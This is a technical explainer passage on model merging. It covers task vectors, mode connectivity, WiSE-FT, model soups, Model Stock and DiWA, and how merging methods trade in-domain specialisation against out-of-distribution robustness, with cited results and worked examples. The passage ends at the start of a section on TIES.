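# Specialisation and out-of-distribution robustness in merged models: how merging methods trade one for the other, and why they differ

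## What does it mean for a merged model to specialise or to stay robust?

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the millions or billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what a network computes. The networks share an architecture and nearly always started as copies of the same model. Merging takes little or no further training, and the merged network is the same size as each of the originals, so it takes no more compute to run. People mostly merge models to combine their skills. Crisostomi's *Model Merging* (2026) gives the example of merging a model that can code with one that can handle Japanese, to get a model that can code in Japanese.

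A merged model specialises to the extent that it does well on the kinds of data its parents were tuned for, and stays robust to the extent that it also does well on other kinds. Merging methods differ a good deal in how specialised and how robust the resulting model is, even when they start from the same parents.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and forgetting

Developers usually build large networks in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training the network on a very large and mixed body of data, such as web text, captioned images or speech in dozens of languages. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the base model on a much smaller dataset from a target domain, task or language, such as chest X-rays or telephone calls in one language. A copy of the base model fine-tuned on one such target is called an expert.

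Fine-tuning on a narrow target often makes a model worse at tasks it could already do, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues took an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. By the time it reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had dropped from 69% to 39%.

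Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights to lower the error on the current batch of target examples. The model's older skills depend on the same weights, and they can be forgotten because the batch contains no examples of them to counteract harmful changes. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) shows that the forgetting in one step is at most proportional to the learning rate (the size of the step) times the square root of the loss on the batch. With a constant learning rate, the risk is therefore greatest early in training, when the loss on the target data is still high. Mixing old examples back in reduces forgetting. When Andreassen and colleagues added ImageNet pictures to the CIFAR-10 training, the classifier kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting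 in language models.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) distinguishes forgetting from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on fresh data from its own target domain, while a model that has forgotten may do very well in that domain and fail in others.

### From experts to a merged model

An expert differs from its base model by some amount at every weight. The list of those differences, the expert's weights minus the base model's weights, is the expert's task vector, a term from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Most merging methods then fit one formula:

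merged model = base model + λ × combined task vectors

The number λ is the scaling coefficient. Everything to the right of the plus sign is the merged update, the total change that the merge makes to the base model's weights. With a single task vector, λ = 1 gives the expert and λ = 0 gives the base model. With several experts, the simplest method is to add their task vectors. Setting λ to one divided by the number of experts then gives the plain average of the experts' weights, called a soup. More elaborate methods trim or reshape the task vectors before adding them.

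Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a lecture-speech expert and 0.48 in a telephone-speech expert. The task vectors at that position are +0.06 and −0.02, which sum to +0.04, so with λ = 0.5 the merged weight is 0.52. Fine-tuning on telephone speech lowered the weight, but merging raised it above the base value. When enough such conflicts make the merged model lose an expert's skill, the loss is called interference.

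He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who introduced the *MergeBench* test suite for merged language models, write that merging should produce a model that performs well on all the experts' tasks (specialisation) without sacrificing the base model's ability to generalise (robustness).

### Why weights can be combined at all

It is not obvious that any of this should work. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the midpoint between two good sets of weights could easily be useless, and often it is. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights, changing only the order of the data and the random alterations applied to the images. They then walked in a straight line from one trained network to the other and measured the error at 30 points along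 the way. Their measure is the error barrier:

barrier = highest error on the line − average error of the two endpoints

In every network but the smallest, the error between the endpoints rose to the level of random guessing. But when Frankle and colleagues trained one network for a while before splitting it into two copies, this barrier disappeared. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for a small network on CIFAR-10, while a larger one on ImageNet needed 20%. Two networks are linearly mode connected if there is almost no barrier between them, which Frankle and colleagues define as at most two percentage points.

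The failures are partly due to the order of the neurons. Crisostomi explains that if you shuffle the neurons within a layer and shuffle the next layer's connections to match, the network still computes the same function. A layer of *d* neurons has *d*! such orderings. Networks trained separately may end up with different ones, in which case averaging their weights averages unrelated neurons.

Pretraining appears to provide the shared start. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned pairs of classifiers from one ImageNet model and found no barrier between them, whereas pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers even when both started from the same weights. On a set of real photographs, the two fine-tuned copies also ended up much closer together, at a distance of 193 against 815 for the pair trained from scratch. On chest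 X-rays the gap was much smaller, 200 against 255. Researchers usually describe pretraining as reaching a basin, a broad region of weights with low error, that ordinary fine-tuning does not leave. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained start the most important single factor in strong connectivity.

Those experiments compared runs on the same data, but merging joins experts trained on different data. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) tested that case with small language models fine-tuned for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. The loss barrier between pairs of experts grew steadily with longer fine-tuning but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the training that gave each expert its best validation score. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the low barrier to their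 fine-tuning method, which trains small low-rank add-on matrices instead of the full weights and so limits how the model can change. The barrier may be higher after full fine-tuning for that long.

### When the straight line fails

Models fine-tuned from the same base model do not always end up in the same basin. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed differed between runs, yet the copies fell into two clusters with large barriers between them. On unfamiliar test sentences, models in one cluster were more sensitive to syntax, while those in the other treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Ignoring word order leads a model to judge that "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared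 the cat". This complicates merging, because the runs can perform similarly on ordinary test data.

He et al. cite a merge of CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat that performed badly even though both models descend from Llama 2. They attribute such failures to differences in the models' architecture and tokenisation.

Other failures seem to come from the tasks. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight experts at a time using five methods. One expert, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned to spot duplicate questions, scored 88.0% alone and 63.2% after merging with each of the five methods. The identical scores suggest that the merged models gave the same answer to nearly every pair. Across their experiments, conflict between the experts' weights hardly correlated with such collapses, while conflict between their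 internal representations correlated strongly. *Will it Merge?* (2026) points to the base model's prior knowledge, because experts lost less in the merge when the base model already did their task fairly well.

### In-domain data and three kinds of out-of-distribution data

In-domain test data come from the same source as one expert's fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from a domain or language on which no expert was fine-tuned. The OOD label covers very different situations, as a speech recognition study shows. In *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation*, Carvalho, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) adapted the multilingual recogniser Whisper to ten collections of European Portuguese, about 350 hours in total, including broadcast news, lectures and telephone speech. To compare with their merged models, they also trained one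 model on all ten collections together, which is called joint fine-tuning. The table gives error rates in per cent, mostly word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken), so lower is better.

| Test data | Base model | Joint fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain: the ten European Portuguese collections | 15.62 | 8.54 |
| New domain, same language: five other European Portuguese collections | 25.21 | 17.65 |
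| Related variety: African and Asian Portuguese | 29.00 | 23.96 |
| Related variety: Brazilian Portuguese | 22.17 | 27.00 |
| Another language: English | 7.17 | 8.83 |
| Other languages: average over 21 in the FLEURS set | 12.06 | 16.25 |

Fine-tuning helped on new domains in the same language, which mainly test transfer, such as whether the gains of experts trained only on adult speech carry over to children's voices. It hurt on English and on the 21 languages, where the base model was already competent and the test is mainly of retention. Results on the related varieties were mixed. Carvalho and colleagues infer that African and Asian Portuguese must be closer to the training data than Brazilian Portuguese is, which is plausible, but their evidence is the same result the inference is meant to explain. A claim that a method "preserves OOD performance" means little unless the reader knows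 which of these tests it refers to.

In image classification too, an average can hide gains on some test sets and losses on others. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning the final layer of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned web images, raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered average accuracy over five shifted test sets from 73.3% to 71.8%. Accuracy rose by almost six points on the shifted set most like ImageNet, a new collection of images gathered by the same method, and fell on the other four, which include sketches and sculptures.

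### Reading the two-axis chart

Researchers compare models by plotting their in-domain performance against their OOD performance. The frontier is the set of models that no other plotted model beats on both.

Four models from the Portuguese study illustrate this, with the 21 FLEURS languages as the OOD axis. Joint fine-tuning has the lowest in-domain error of the four (8.54), so none of the others beats it on both axes and it is on the frontier. Task arithmetic, the plain scaled sum of task vectors, is also on the frontier, with errors of 10.23 in-domain and 11.78 on FLEURS. Compared with task arithmetic, joint fine-tuning has about 1.7 points less error in-domain but 4.5 points more on other languages. The base model (15.62 and 12.06) and a TIES merge (10.45 and 19.77) are off the frontier because task arithmetic beats them on both axes. TIES, which trims task vectors and settles disagreements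 of sign, raised error on other languages by nearly eight points relative to the base model, while task arithmetic reached slightly lower in-domain error than TIES without any such increase.

A model can lose robustness without becoming more specialised. Two models can have the same in-domain accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, and specialisation does not explain that difference.

The frontier on any such chart depends on which models are compared and which OOD test is used for the second axis. On new European Portuguese domains, for example, TIES and task arithmetic are almost level (17.76 and 17.63). Each point also shows a method at only one setting. Carvalho and colleagues used the defaults recommended by each method's inventors, and a different λ would have moved the point.

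### Effective robustness

Image classification has a finer measure. Across many classifiers trained in the standard way, in-domain accuracy predicts OOD accuracy closely: after a rescaling of both, the points fall near a straight line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines effective robustness as the height of a model above that line:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from in-domain accuracy

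Andreassen and colleagues fitted a line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on its re-collected test set. It predicts that a model with 80% in-domain accuracy will score about 69% on the new set. A model that scores 72% instead is roughly three points above the line, and that gap is its effective robustness. A weak model can also be above the line, so the 2020 paper adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes OOD accuracy. By that paper's standard, a technique should improve both.

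Andreassen and colleagues tracked effective robustness through fine-tuning. In pretrained models it rose, peaked partway through, and then fell as training converged, reaching zero on the re-collected ImageNet test, although some remained on two harder test sets. Models trained from random weights never had a significant amount. During the decline, OOD accuracy kept rising, but by less than the in-domain gains predicted, so this loss differs from catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in old ImageNet images, a remedy for forgetting, preserved most of the old skill but none of the effective robustness. None of the other remedies they tried preserved effective robustness at high accuracy, though Wortsman and colleagues soon had more success by averaging the fine-tuned weights with those of the base model.

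## Why can averaging fine-tuned weights help on familiar and unfamiliar data at once?

Wortsman and colleagues call their averaging method WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It needs a base model and one fine-tuned copy, and it takes a weighted average of the two at every weight:

merged weights = (1 − α) × base weights + α × fine-tuned weights

This amounts to adding α times the task vector to the base model, so α is the scaling coefficient λ for a single expert.

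The main experiments used CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. CLIP can classify a picture before any fine-tuning, by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon", so the models at both ends of the line can classify ImageNet pictures. The OOD data were five test sets that show ImageNet's classes in unfamiliar forms: newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), paintings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches, objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet), and photographs that an older network had misclassified (ImageNet-A). Later studies of CLIP mostly reuse these sets, so their OOD figures measure performance on new image domains rather than new languages.

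### The curve between base and fine-tuned weights

One might expect accuracy to slide evenly from the base model's score to the fine-tuned model's as α goes from 0 to 1. Wortsman and colleagues found accuracy at or above that straight line for every α, on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets, and some intermediate α beat both ends. On a chart with ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical one, the curve climbs up and to the right from the base model, then bends and drops towards the fine-tuned model. These are the 2021 figures for a large CLIP model, with all of its weights fine-tuned:

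| Model | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (α = 0) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned model (α = 1) | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The midpoint does better than both the base model and the fine-tuned model, on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Its gain over the fine-tuned model is small on ImageNet (0.6 points) and large on the shifted sets (8.3 points). Its gain over the base model varies a lot between shifted sets. It is 9 points on the newly collected photographs, which are the most like ImageNet, but only 0.4 on renditions, where averaging mostly restored accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

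Averaging can help even when the base model is poor at the task. Before fine-tuning, CLIP scored below 30% on satellite and wildlife photographs from new places, yet the midpoint beat the fine-tuned model by 3.5 points on the satellite photographs and 6.2 points on the wildlife ones. But averaging does not always improve accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. With a different base model, pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs, α = 0.8 gained 2.2 points under shift, while ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's.

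Averaging also made the result less dependent on the fine-tuning settings. Models fine-tuned at two different learning rates could differ by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data, so a developer who checked only ImageNet accuracy would miss the difference. With WiSE-FT, the developer can fine-tune at the higher rate and choose α afterwards without retraining.

### Soups of many fine-tuned models

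Developers commonly fine-tune a model dozens of times with different settings, keep the copy that scores best on held-out data and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the copies' weights instead. A uniform soup is the plain average of all the copies. To make a greedy soup, they ranked the copies by held-out accuracy, started with the best, and tried adding each of the others in turn, keeping a copy only if the soup's held-out accuracy did not fall. The held-out images were about 2% of ImageNet's training set, so the selection used no OOD data.

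"Model soups" fine-tuned a small CLIP model 72 times, choosing the learning rate, weight decay, training length, label smoothing and image alterations at random each time. The greedy soup kept five of the copies.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single copy on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup of 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
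| Ensemble (averaged outputs) | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup and the ensemble both improved on the best copy on both measures, but the soup runs as a single model, while the ensemble runs every member on every image. The uniform soup gained 3.6 points under shift and lost 0.4 on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to copies trained at high learning rates, which can be separated from the others by an error barrier. Those copies also tend to score worse alone, so the greedy procedure leaves them out.

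The gains were smaller for a much larger image model that already had little room to improve. A greedy soup of 14 of its 58 fine-tuned copies scored 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% under distribution shift, compared with 90.72% and 84.38% for the single copy that did best on held-out data. For the language model BERT, soups raised scores by 0.7 points on one text classification task and 0.5 on another, but brought no gain on the other two. The evidence for soups was therefore much stronger for images than for language.

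### How much comes from the random seed alone

Some of the copies in those soups were better than others, which makes it hard to tell what averaging itself contributes. Jang, Yun and Han (2024) avoided this problem in *Model Stock* by fine-tuning the small CLIP model 50 times and changing only the random seed, which controls things like the order of the data.

| Models averaged | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) |
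|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 5 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

Both measures rose, and the gain under distribution shift was nearly three times the gain on ImageNet. Averaging just two models produced more than half of each gain.

Within each layer, the 50 task vectors also had almost the same length, and every pair formed almost the same angle. We would expect this if each task vector were the sum of an update shared by all runs and random noise specific to that run. In a space with millions of dimensions, independent noise vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other. Averaging N runs leaves the shared update unchanged and divides the squared length of the noise by N. Jang and colleagues call the point where the noise would be zero the centre, and estimate it by averaging all 50 models.

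### Model Stock's rule

Training 50 models to remove noise is expensive. Model Stock uses the base model to get closer to the centre with as few as two. In each layer it averages the task vectors and then shrinks the average towards the base model:

merged weights = base weights + λ × average task vector

For two models whose task vectors form an angle θ,

λ = 2 cos θ / (1 + cos θ)

and for N models,

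λ = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

Here λ multiplies the average of the task vectors, so λ = 1 is the plain soup. The formula follows from treating each task vector as a shared update plus noise. If every task vector has length 1, the shared part has squared length cos θ and the noise has squared length 1 − cos θ. Averaging N models reduces the noise to (1 − cos θ)/N, and λ is the shared part's fraction of the average's squared length. With two models and a cosine of 0.5, λ is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67. With ten models and the same cosine, λ rises to 0.91 because the average contains less noise. λ is 1 when the updates are identical and 0, which gives the base model, when they are at right angles.

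Jang and colleagues reached 79.9% on ImageNet and 51.0% under shift with two models, merging them at the end of every training epoch. Their reproduction of the uniform soup needed 48 models to reach 79.8% and 52.1%. When they merged only once, after training, the rule differed from plain averaging almost entirely in robustness. With two models, the rule reached 80.3% on ImageNet and 50.4% under shift, compared with 80.2% and 47.8% for plain averaging.

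They attribute these gains to closeness to the centre. Their measurements support this for ImageNet but not for the shifted sets. Model Stock with two models was 7.62 units from the estimated centre, about as far as a plain average of three models (7.44), yet it scored 2.2 points higher under shift. It also scored about 1.5 points higher than the 50-model average, which is the estimated centre itself. Using four models instead of two brought Model Stock closer to the centre, but its OOD accuracy fell from 50.4% to 49.8%. The shrinkage probably helps under shift because it keeps the merged model nearer the base model, regardless of its effect on the noise.

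### Two checks from 2026

*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) tests a search that tunes the merge on validation images, using the two fine-tuned CLIP models published with Model Stock. Its baselines are also informative because every merge uses the same base model and the same two fine-tuned models. Its OOD mean covers three of the five usual sets, so it is not comparable with the means above.

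| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketches (%) | OOD mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.3 | 31.8 | 67.7 | 42.2 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuned copy 1 | 78.2 | 23.8 | 58.7 | 41.4 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuned copy 2 | 78.4 | 25.0 | 59.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 |
| Plain soup of both | 79.0 | 26.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | 79.7 | 32.4 | 67.1 | 47.1 | 48.9 |

The soup beat both copies on every test set, but it recovered only a little over a third of the OOD accuracy that the two copies had lost on average during fine-tuning, and it beat the base model only on sketches. Someone who wants to keep the base model's abilities would still count this as a loss of robustness. Model Stock did better than the base model on average, though not on renditions. Whether averaging helps on both kinds of data can therefore depend on whether the merged model is compared with the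 fine-tuned copies or with the base model.

The second check concerns the choice of models to merge. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, took 70 of the published CLIP copies from the soup experiments and merged all 2,415 possible pairs with Model Stock. They compared each merged model with the better of its two parents, separately on ImageNet and under shift. Many merged models did worse on both. Only a subset of pairs whose task vectors were well aligned, with a high cosine between them, improved on both.

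The comparison is demanding because the better parent on ImageNet may not be the better one under shift. There is also less room for improvement when the parents are already good. Merging the copy that was best on ImageNet (80.4%) with the one that was best under shift (50.7%) gave 79.4% on ImageNet and 50.5% under shift, slightly below the better parent on each measure. Merging the copy that was worst on ImageNet with the one that was worst under shift gave 78.1% and 47.8%, although neither parent had exceeded 76.5% on ImageNet or 38.6% under shift.

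Using Model Stock to study alignment is also a problem because its rule makes λ small when two updates are poorly aligned. A small λ moves the merged model towards the base model, which was weaker on ImageNet than most fine-tuned copies. Some of the ImageNet loss in poorly aligned pairs may therefore come from this shift and not from conflict between the updates. Testing plain averages of the same pairs would separate the two effects. The layer-by-layer evidence is also limited, since Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues illustrate it with one randomly chosen pair from each group.

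Their follow-up test is more convincing because it uses plain soups. They started with the copy that was best on ImageNet and added any copy whose average cosine with the current ingredients exceeded a threshold. The result was competitive with the ordinary greedy soup, although they chose the later ingredients without measuring accuracy.

This seems to contradict an earlier finding in *Model soups*, that averaging two copies helps more when the angle between their task vectors is wider, but the two studies measured different things. *Model soups* compared the averaged model's accuracy with the mean of its parents' accuracies, pooled ImageNet with the shifted sets, and used plain averaging. An averaged model can do much better than the mean of its parents and still do worse than the better parent, especially if the parents differ in accuracy. Both results are compatible with averaging helping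 most when the copies are different enough to correct each other's mistakes but close enough to average.

### Errors that the models do not share

Combining models to cancel their individual mistakes is an old idea in statistics. An ensemble does it by averaging outputs. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, apply the same reasoning to weights. If the models are close together, the network is approximately linear in its weights between them, so averaging the weights gives nearly the same outputs as averaging the outputs. For M models from similar training runs, the expected squared error is then

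error = bias² + variance / M + covariance × (M − 1) / M + locality term

averaged over the test examples. The bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible runs. The variance measures how far a single run's prediction strays from that average, and the covariance measures how far two runs stray together. The locality term grows with the squared distance between the models and their average, and covers the error in treating the network as linear.

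Suppose the variance is 10 and the covariance is 4. Together, these terms add 10 to the error for a single model, 5 + 2 = 7 for an average of two, and about 4 for an average of very many. Averaging removes only the part of the error that the runs do not share, and it leaves the bias unchanged. The method, called DiWA, therefore averages models from separate runs with different settings to lower the covariance. It starts all the runs from the same weights and keeps their settings moderate to limit the locality term.

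This gives a reason why averaging helps on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and why it helps more on unfamiliar data. Training examples constrain what every run predicts for similar inputs, so the runs mostly agree in-domain. Far from the training data, the constraint is weaker and their predictions vary more. Ramé and colleagues prove that this variance grows with the distance between training and test inputs, although their proof assumes a very wide network and training examples that barely interact. The 50 runs that differed only in their seed fit the prediction well, since averaging them gained 0.9 points on ImageNet and 2.5 points under distribution shift.

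The direct tests used OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Ramé and colleagues trained models on clip art, product pictures and photographs, then tested them on art. An average beat its member models by more when those models made different mistakes. An average of 60 models from separate runs gradually overtook an average of 60 snapshots from a single run, which are more alike. When the training settings were extreme or the final layers started from different weights, the average could be worse than its members. On a standard benchmark of five datasets that holds out one domain at a time, single models had a mean accuracy of 65.6% on the unseen domains, compared with 67.6% for averages of 20 runs and 68.0% for averages of 60.

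DiWA's decomposition also implies that averaging won't help when the link between inputs and labels changes, because every run then makes the same mistake, and averaging doesn't reduce this shared error, or bias. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this on a dataset of coloured digits, where averaging did not help when the correlation between colour and label was reversed at test time.

The decomposition does not explain merges with the base model well. It assumes that all the averaged models come from the same kind of training run, but one of the two models in WiSE-FT was not trained on the fine-tuning data. It also cannot explain why Model Stock beats the 50-model average under shift. Averaging 50 models already removes nearly all of the noise between runs, so the fine-tuned models must share most of the remaining error. Moving towards the base model reduces that shared error, presumably because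 the base model makes different mistakes.

### Different spurious features

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) studied this mix of base and fine-tuned weights in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. In every shifted test set, they found a substantial number of images that the WiSE-FT average got right even though the base model and the fine-tuned model both got them wrong. Choosing the better of the two models for each image could not have produced those correct answers.

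They explain them by the features that each model relies on. An invariant feature, such as an animal's shape, indicates the right label everywhere. A spurious one, such as the background, happens to go with the label in the training data. In their example, one model uses shape and background and the other shape and fur. In training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. Then comes a brown dog on grass. The scores for dog, cow and camel are:

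| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each model chooses a different wrong animal, but their average is correct. Much of the earlier work on OOD accuracy tried to make models ignore spurious features altogether. Averaging instead benefits from a larger and more varied set of spurious features, because each one then has less influence.

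In a simplified mathematical version, two models each use two invariant features and three spurious ones, and they share no features. With probability p, a spurious feature stops following the label and takes a random value among three classes. A single model fails mainly when all three of its spurious features point to the same wrong class, and its error rate is p³/9. For the ensemble to fail, at least five of the six spurious features must point to the same wrong class, and its error rate is 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729. At p = 0.9, the error rate is 8.1% for a single model and 2.7% for the ensemble.

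To test this, Lin and colleagues made a dataset of digits, each shown with 32 coloured patches that acted as separate spurious features. Two networks that scored 71.1% and 71.8% under a moderate shift reached 78.6% as an ensemble. Under the most severe shift, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble scored 29.3%. With only one coloured patch, the ensemble gained little because both networks learned to use that patch, which agrees with DiWA's failure on coloured digits. The two accounts describe much the same mechanism, in which combining models doesn't remove the harm from a spurious feature that all of them rely on.

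That experiment averaged the models' outputs, not their weights. The evidence on real images comes from WiSE-FT itself, including heat maps in which the two parent models use different parts of a picture and the merged model uses more of them. The theory also doesn't explain the gain on familiar data, because it assumes every model is already almost perfect there.

In the soup experiments, ensembles usually beat soups on ImageNet and soups beat ensembles under shift. DiWA's approximation doesn't explain this difference, since the two should tie if averaging weights merely imitated averaging outputs. The simplified network of Lin and colleagues offers an explanation. In it, a feature that both models use has twice as much influence when the weights are averaged as when the outputs are averaged. This helps when the shared features are mostly invariant and can hurt when they are spurious.

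For errors to cancel, neither model's scores can dominate the other's. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only CLIP's final layer, the fine-tuned model gave more decisive scores on ImageNet and the base model did so on most shifted data, so the better model tended to have more influence on the average. With all the weights fine-tuned, Lin and colleagues found the fine-tuned model badly overconfident, with an average confidence above 70% on ImageNet-A but an accuracy of 37%. They fine-tuned again with two standard methods that discourage overconfidence, blurring the labels and blending pairs of images, before averaging with the base model. Mean accuracy on the five shifted sets rose from 63.0% to 64.9%, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (81.7% and 81.6%). Dividing the original fine-tuned weights by a constant before averaging gave nearly the same benefit, which suggests that the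 gain came mainly from balancing the two models rather than from better fine-tuning.

### Flat minima

A third explanation is that averaging moves the weights towards the middle of a flat region of the loss surface. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a little in any direction. New data change the loss surface, so the loss should rise less for a model in the middle of a wide, flat region than for one near its edge. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (Ding, Liang and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea through earlier methods that average many points along a single training run to find a flatter minimum.

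Some of the evidence fits this explanation. When Jang and colleagues mapped ImageNet test error around their fine-tuned models, individual models lay at the edge of the low-error region and the average of 50 models lay near its lowest point. They also added random noise to that average, scaled to match the natural spread of the fine-tuned models. The noisy weights scored about as well on ImageNet as trained models at the same distance from the centre, though no training run had produced them. A model's position in the region therefore seems to matter for in-domain accuracy, whether or not training put it there.

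Ramé and colleagues raise three objections to flatness as an account of OOD accuracy:

- The mathematical bound behind it contains a separate term for the difference between training and test data, and flatness does nothing to reduce that term.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat minima directly, does worse on unseen domains than weight averaging.
- Combining that method with averaging helps on in-domain data but not on unseen domains.

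The last two objections are hard to answer if flatness is meant to be the main cause of the gain under distribution shift, but flatness could still help in-domain.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the shape of the loss surface determines whether averaging weights is safe, while the benefit has to come from mistakes that the models do not share. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the difference in loss between a soup of two models and an ensemble of the same two. One term depends on how the loss curves along the line between the models, and favours the soup if the line crosses a valley. The other depends on how much the models' outputs disagree, and favours the ensemble unless the soup is confident in its predictions. The formula predicted the measured differences well, except for models trained at the highest learning rate. But a valley does not guarantee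 a gain, because its lowest point may be at one of the two models.

### Experts trained on different data

In the soup and Model Stock experiments, all the models were fine-tuned on the same images. But when experts are trained on different domains, some of the difference between their task vectors comes from what each one learned about its own domain, and averaging reduces that along with the noise. If ten experts each make a useful change that the others lack, a plain average shrinks each change to a tenth of its size.

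Model Stock's rule would make this worse, because it treats disagreement between experts as noise. For two experts whose task vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the rule gives λ = 0.18, so the merged model contains only 9% of each task vector. That would protect the base model's abilities but lose most of the specialisation.

Ding and colleagues tried to deal with the conflict before merging. They fine-tuned a separate CLIP image encoder for each training domain, adding suitable examples from the other domains. They also penalised each encoder for departing from the average direction of the updates, so that opposite changes would not cancel in the merge. This method requires control over the experts' training. Someone merging existing experts can choose only how to combine their task vectors.

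## How do the merging methods build different updates from the same models?

Merging methods differ in how they turn the task vectors of T experts into a merged update. Four invented task vectors over three weights are enough to show the differences:

| Expert | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

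Real changes are usually hundreds of times smaller, but only the proportions matter here. Weight 1 changed much only in expert A. Weight 2 rose by similar amounts in all four experts. Weight 3 changed a lot in experts B and C, but in opposite directions.

Carvalho and colleagues sort merging methods by what they operate on. Soups and Model Stock combine the models' full weights. Task arithmetic, TIES, PCB and SCE treat each expert's changes, called its task vector, as a flat list of numbers. TSV-M, Iso-C and Iso-CTS keep those changes in each layer's matrices.

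### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic sums the task vectors, multiplies the sum by the scaling coefficient λ, and adds the result to the base model. In the example, the sum is (0.8, 1.6, −0.2). Its length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is 1.80. With λ = 1/4, the merged update is (0.2, 0.4, −0.05) and its length is 0.45.

That second result is the soup, because task arithmetic with λ = 1/T always gives the soup. At λ = 1, task arithmetic adds the full sum to the base model. Carvalho and colleagues also tested a soup that includes the base model, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1/(T + 1). Any difference between the results of a soup and task arithmetic on the same experts comes entirely from λ.

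*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* chooses λ on held-out validation data. *TIES-MERGING* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) recommends 0.4 when there are no such data. In its merges of experts tuned from the language model T5-Large, the λ that worked best on validation data was 0.9 or 1.0 for pairs, 0.6 to 0.8 for groups of four, and 0.5 for all seven. A soup would have used 0.5, 0.25 and 0.14, so the updates with tuned λ were about two to three and a half times as long as the soup's. The validation data came from the experts' own tasks, so these results don't show which λ is best for unfamiliar data.

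The best λ falls as experts are added because the changes they share add up. With ten experts and λ = 0.4, a change that only one expert made enters the merged model at 40% of its size, while a change that all ten made enters at 400%, so no single λ suits both.

Task vectors can also be subtracted. Suppose a developer wants to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews but has labels only for Amazon reviews. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* starts with the task vector for Amazon sentiment, adds the vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracts the vector from training on unlabelled Amazon text. The resulting model classified Yelp reviews slightly better than a model tuned on Amazon labels alone.

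### TIES

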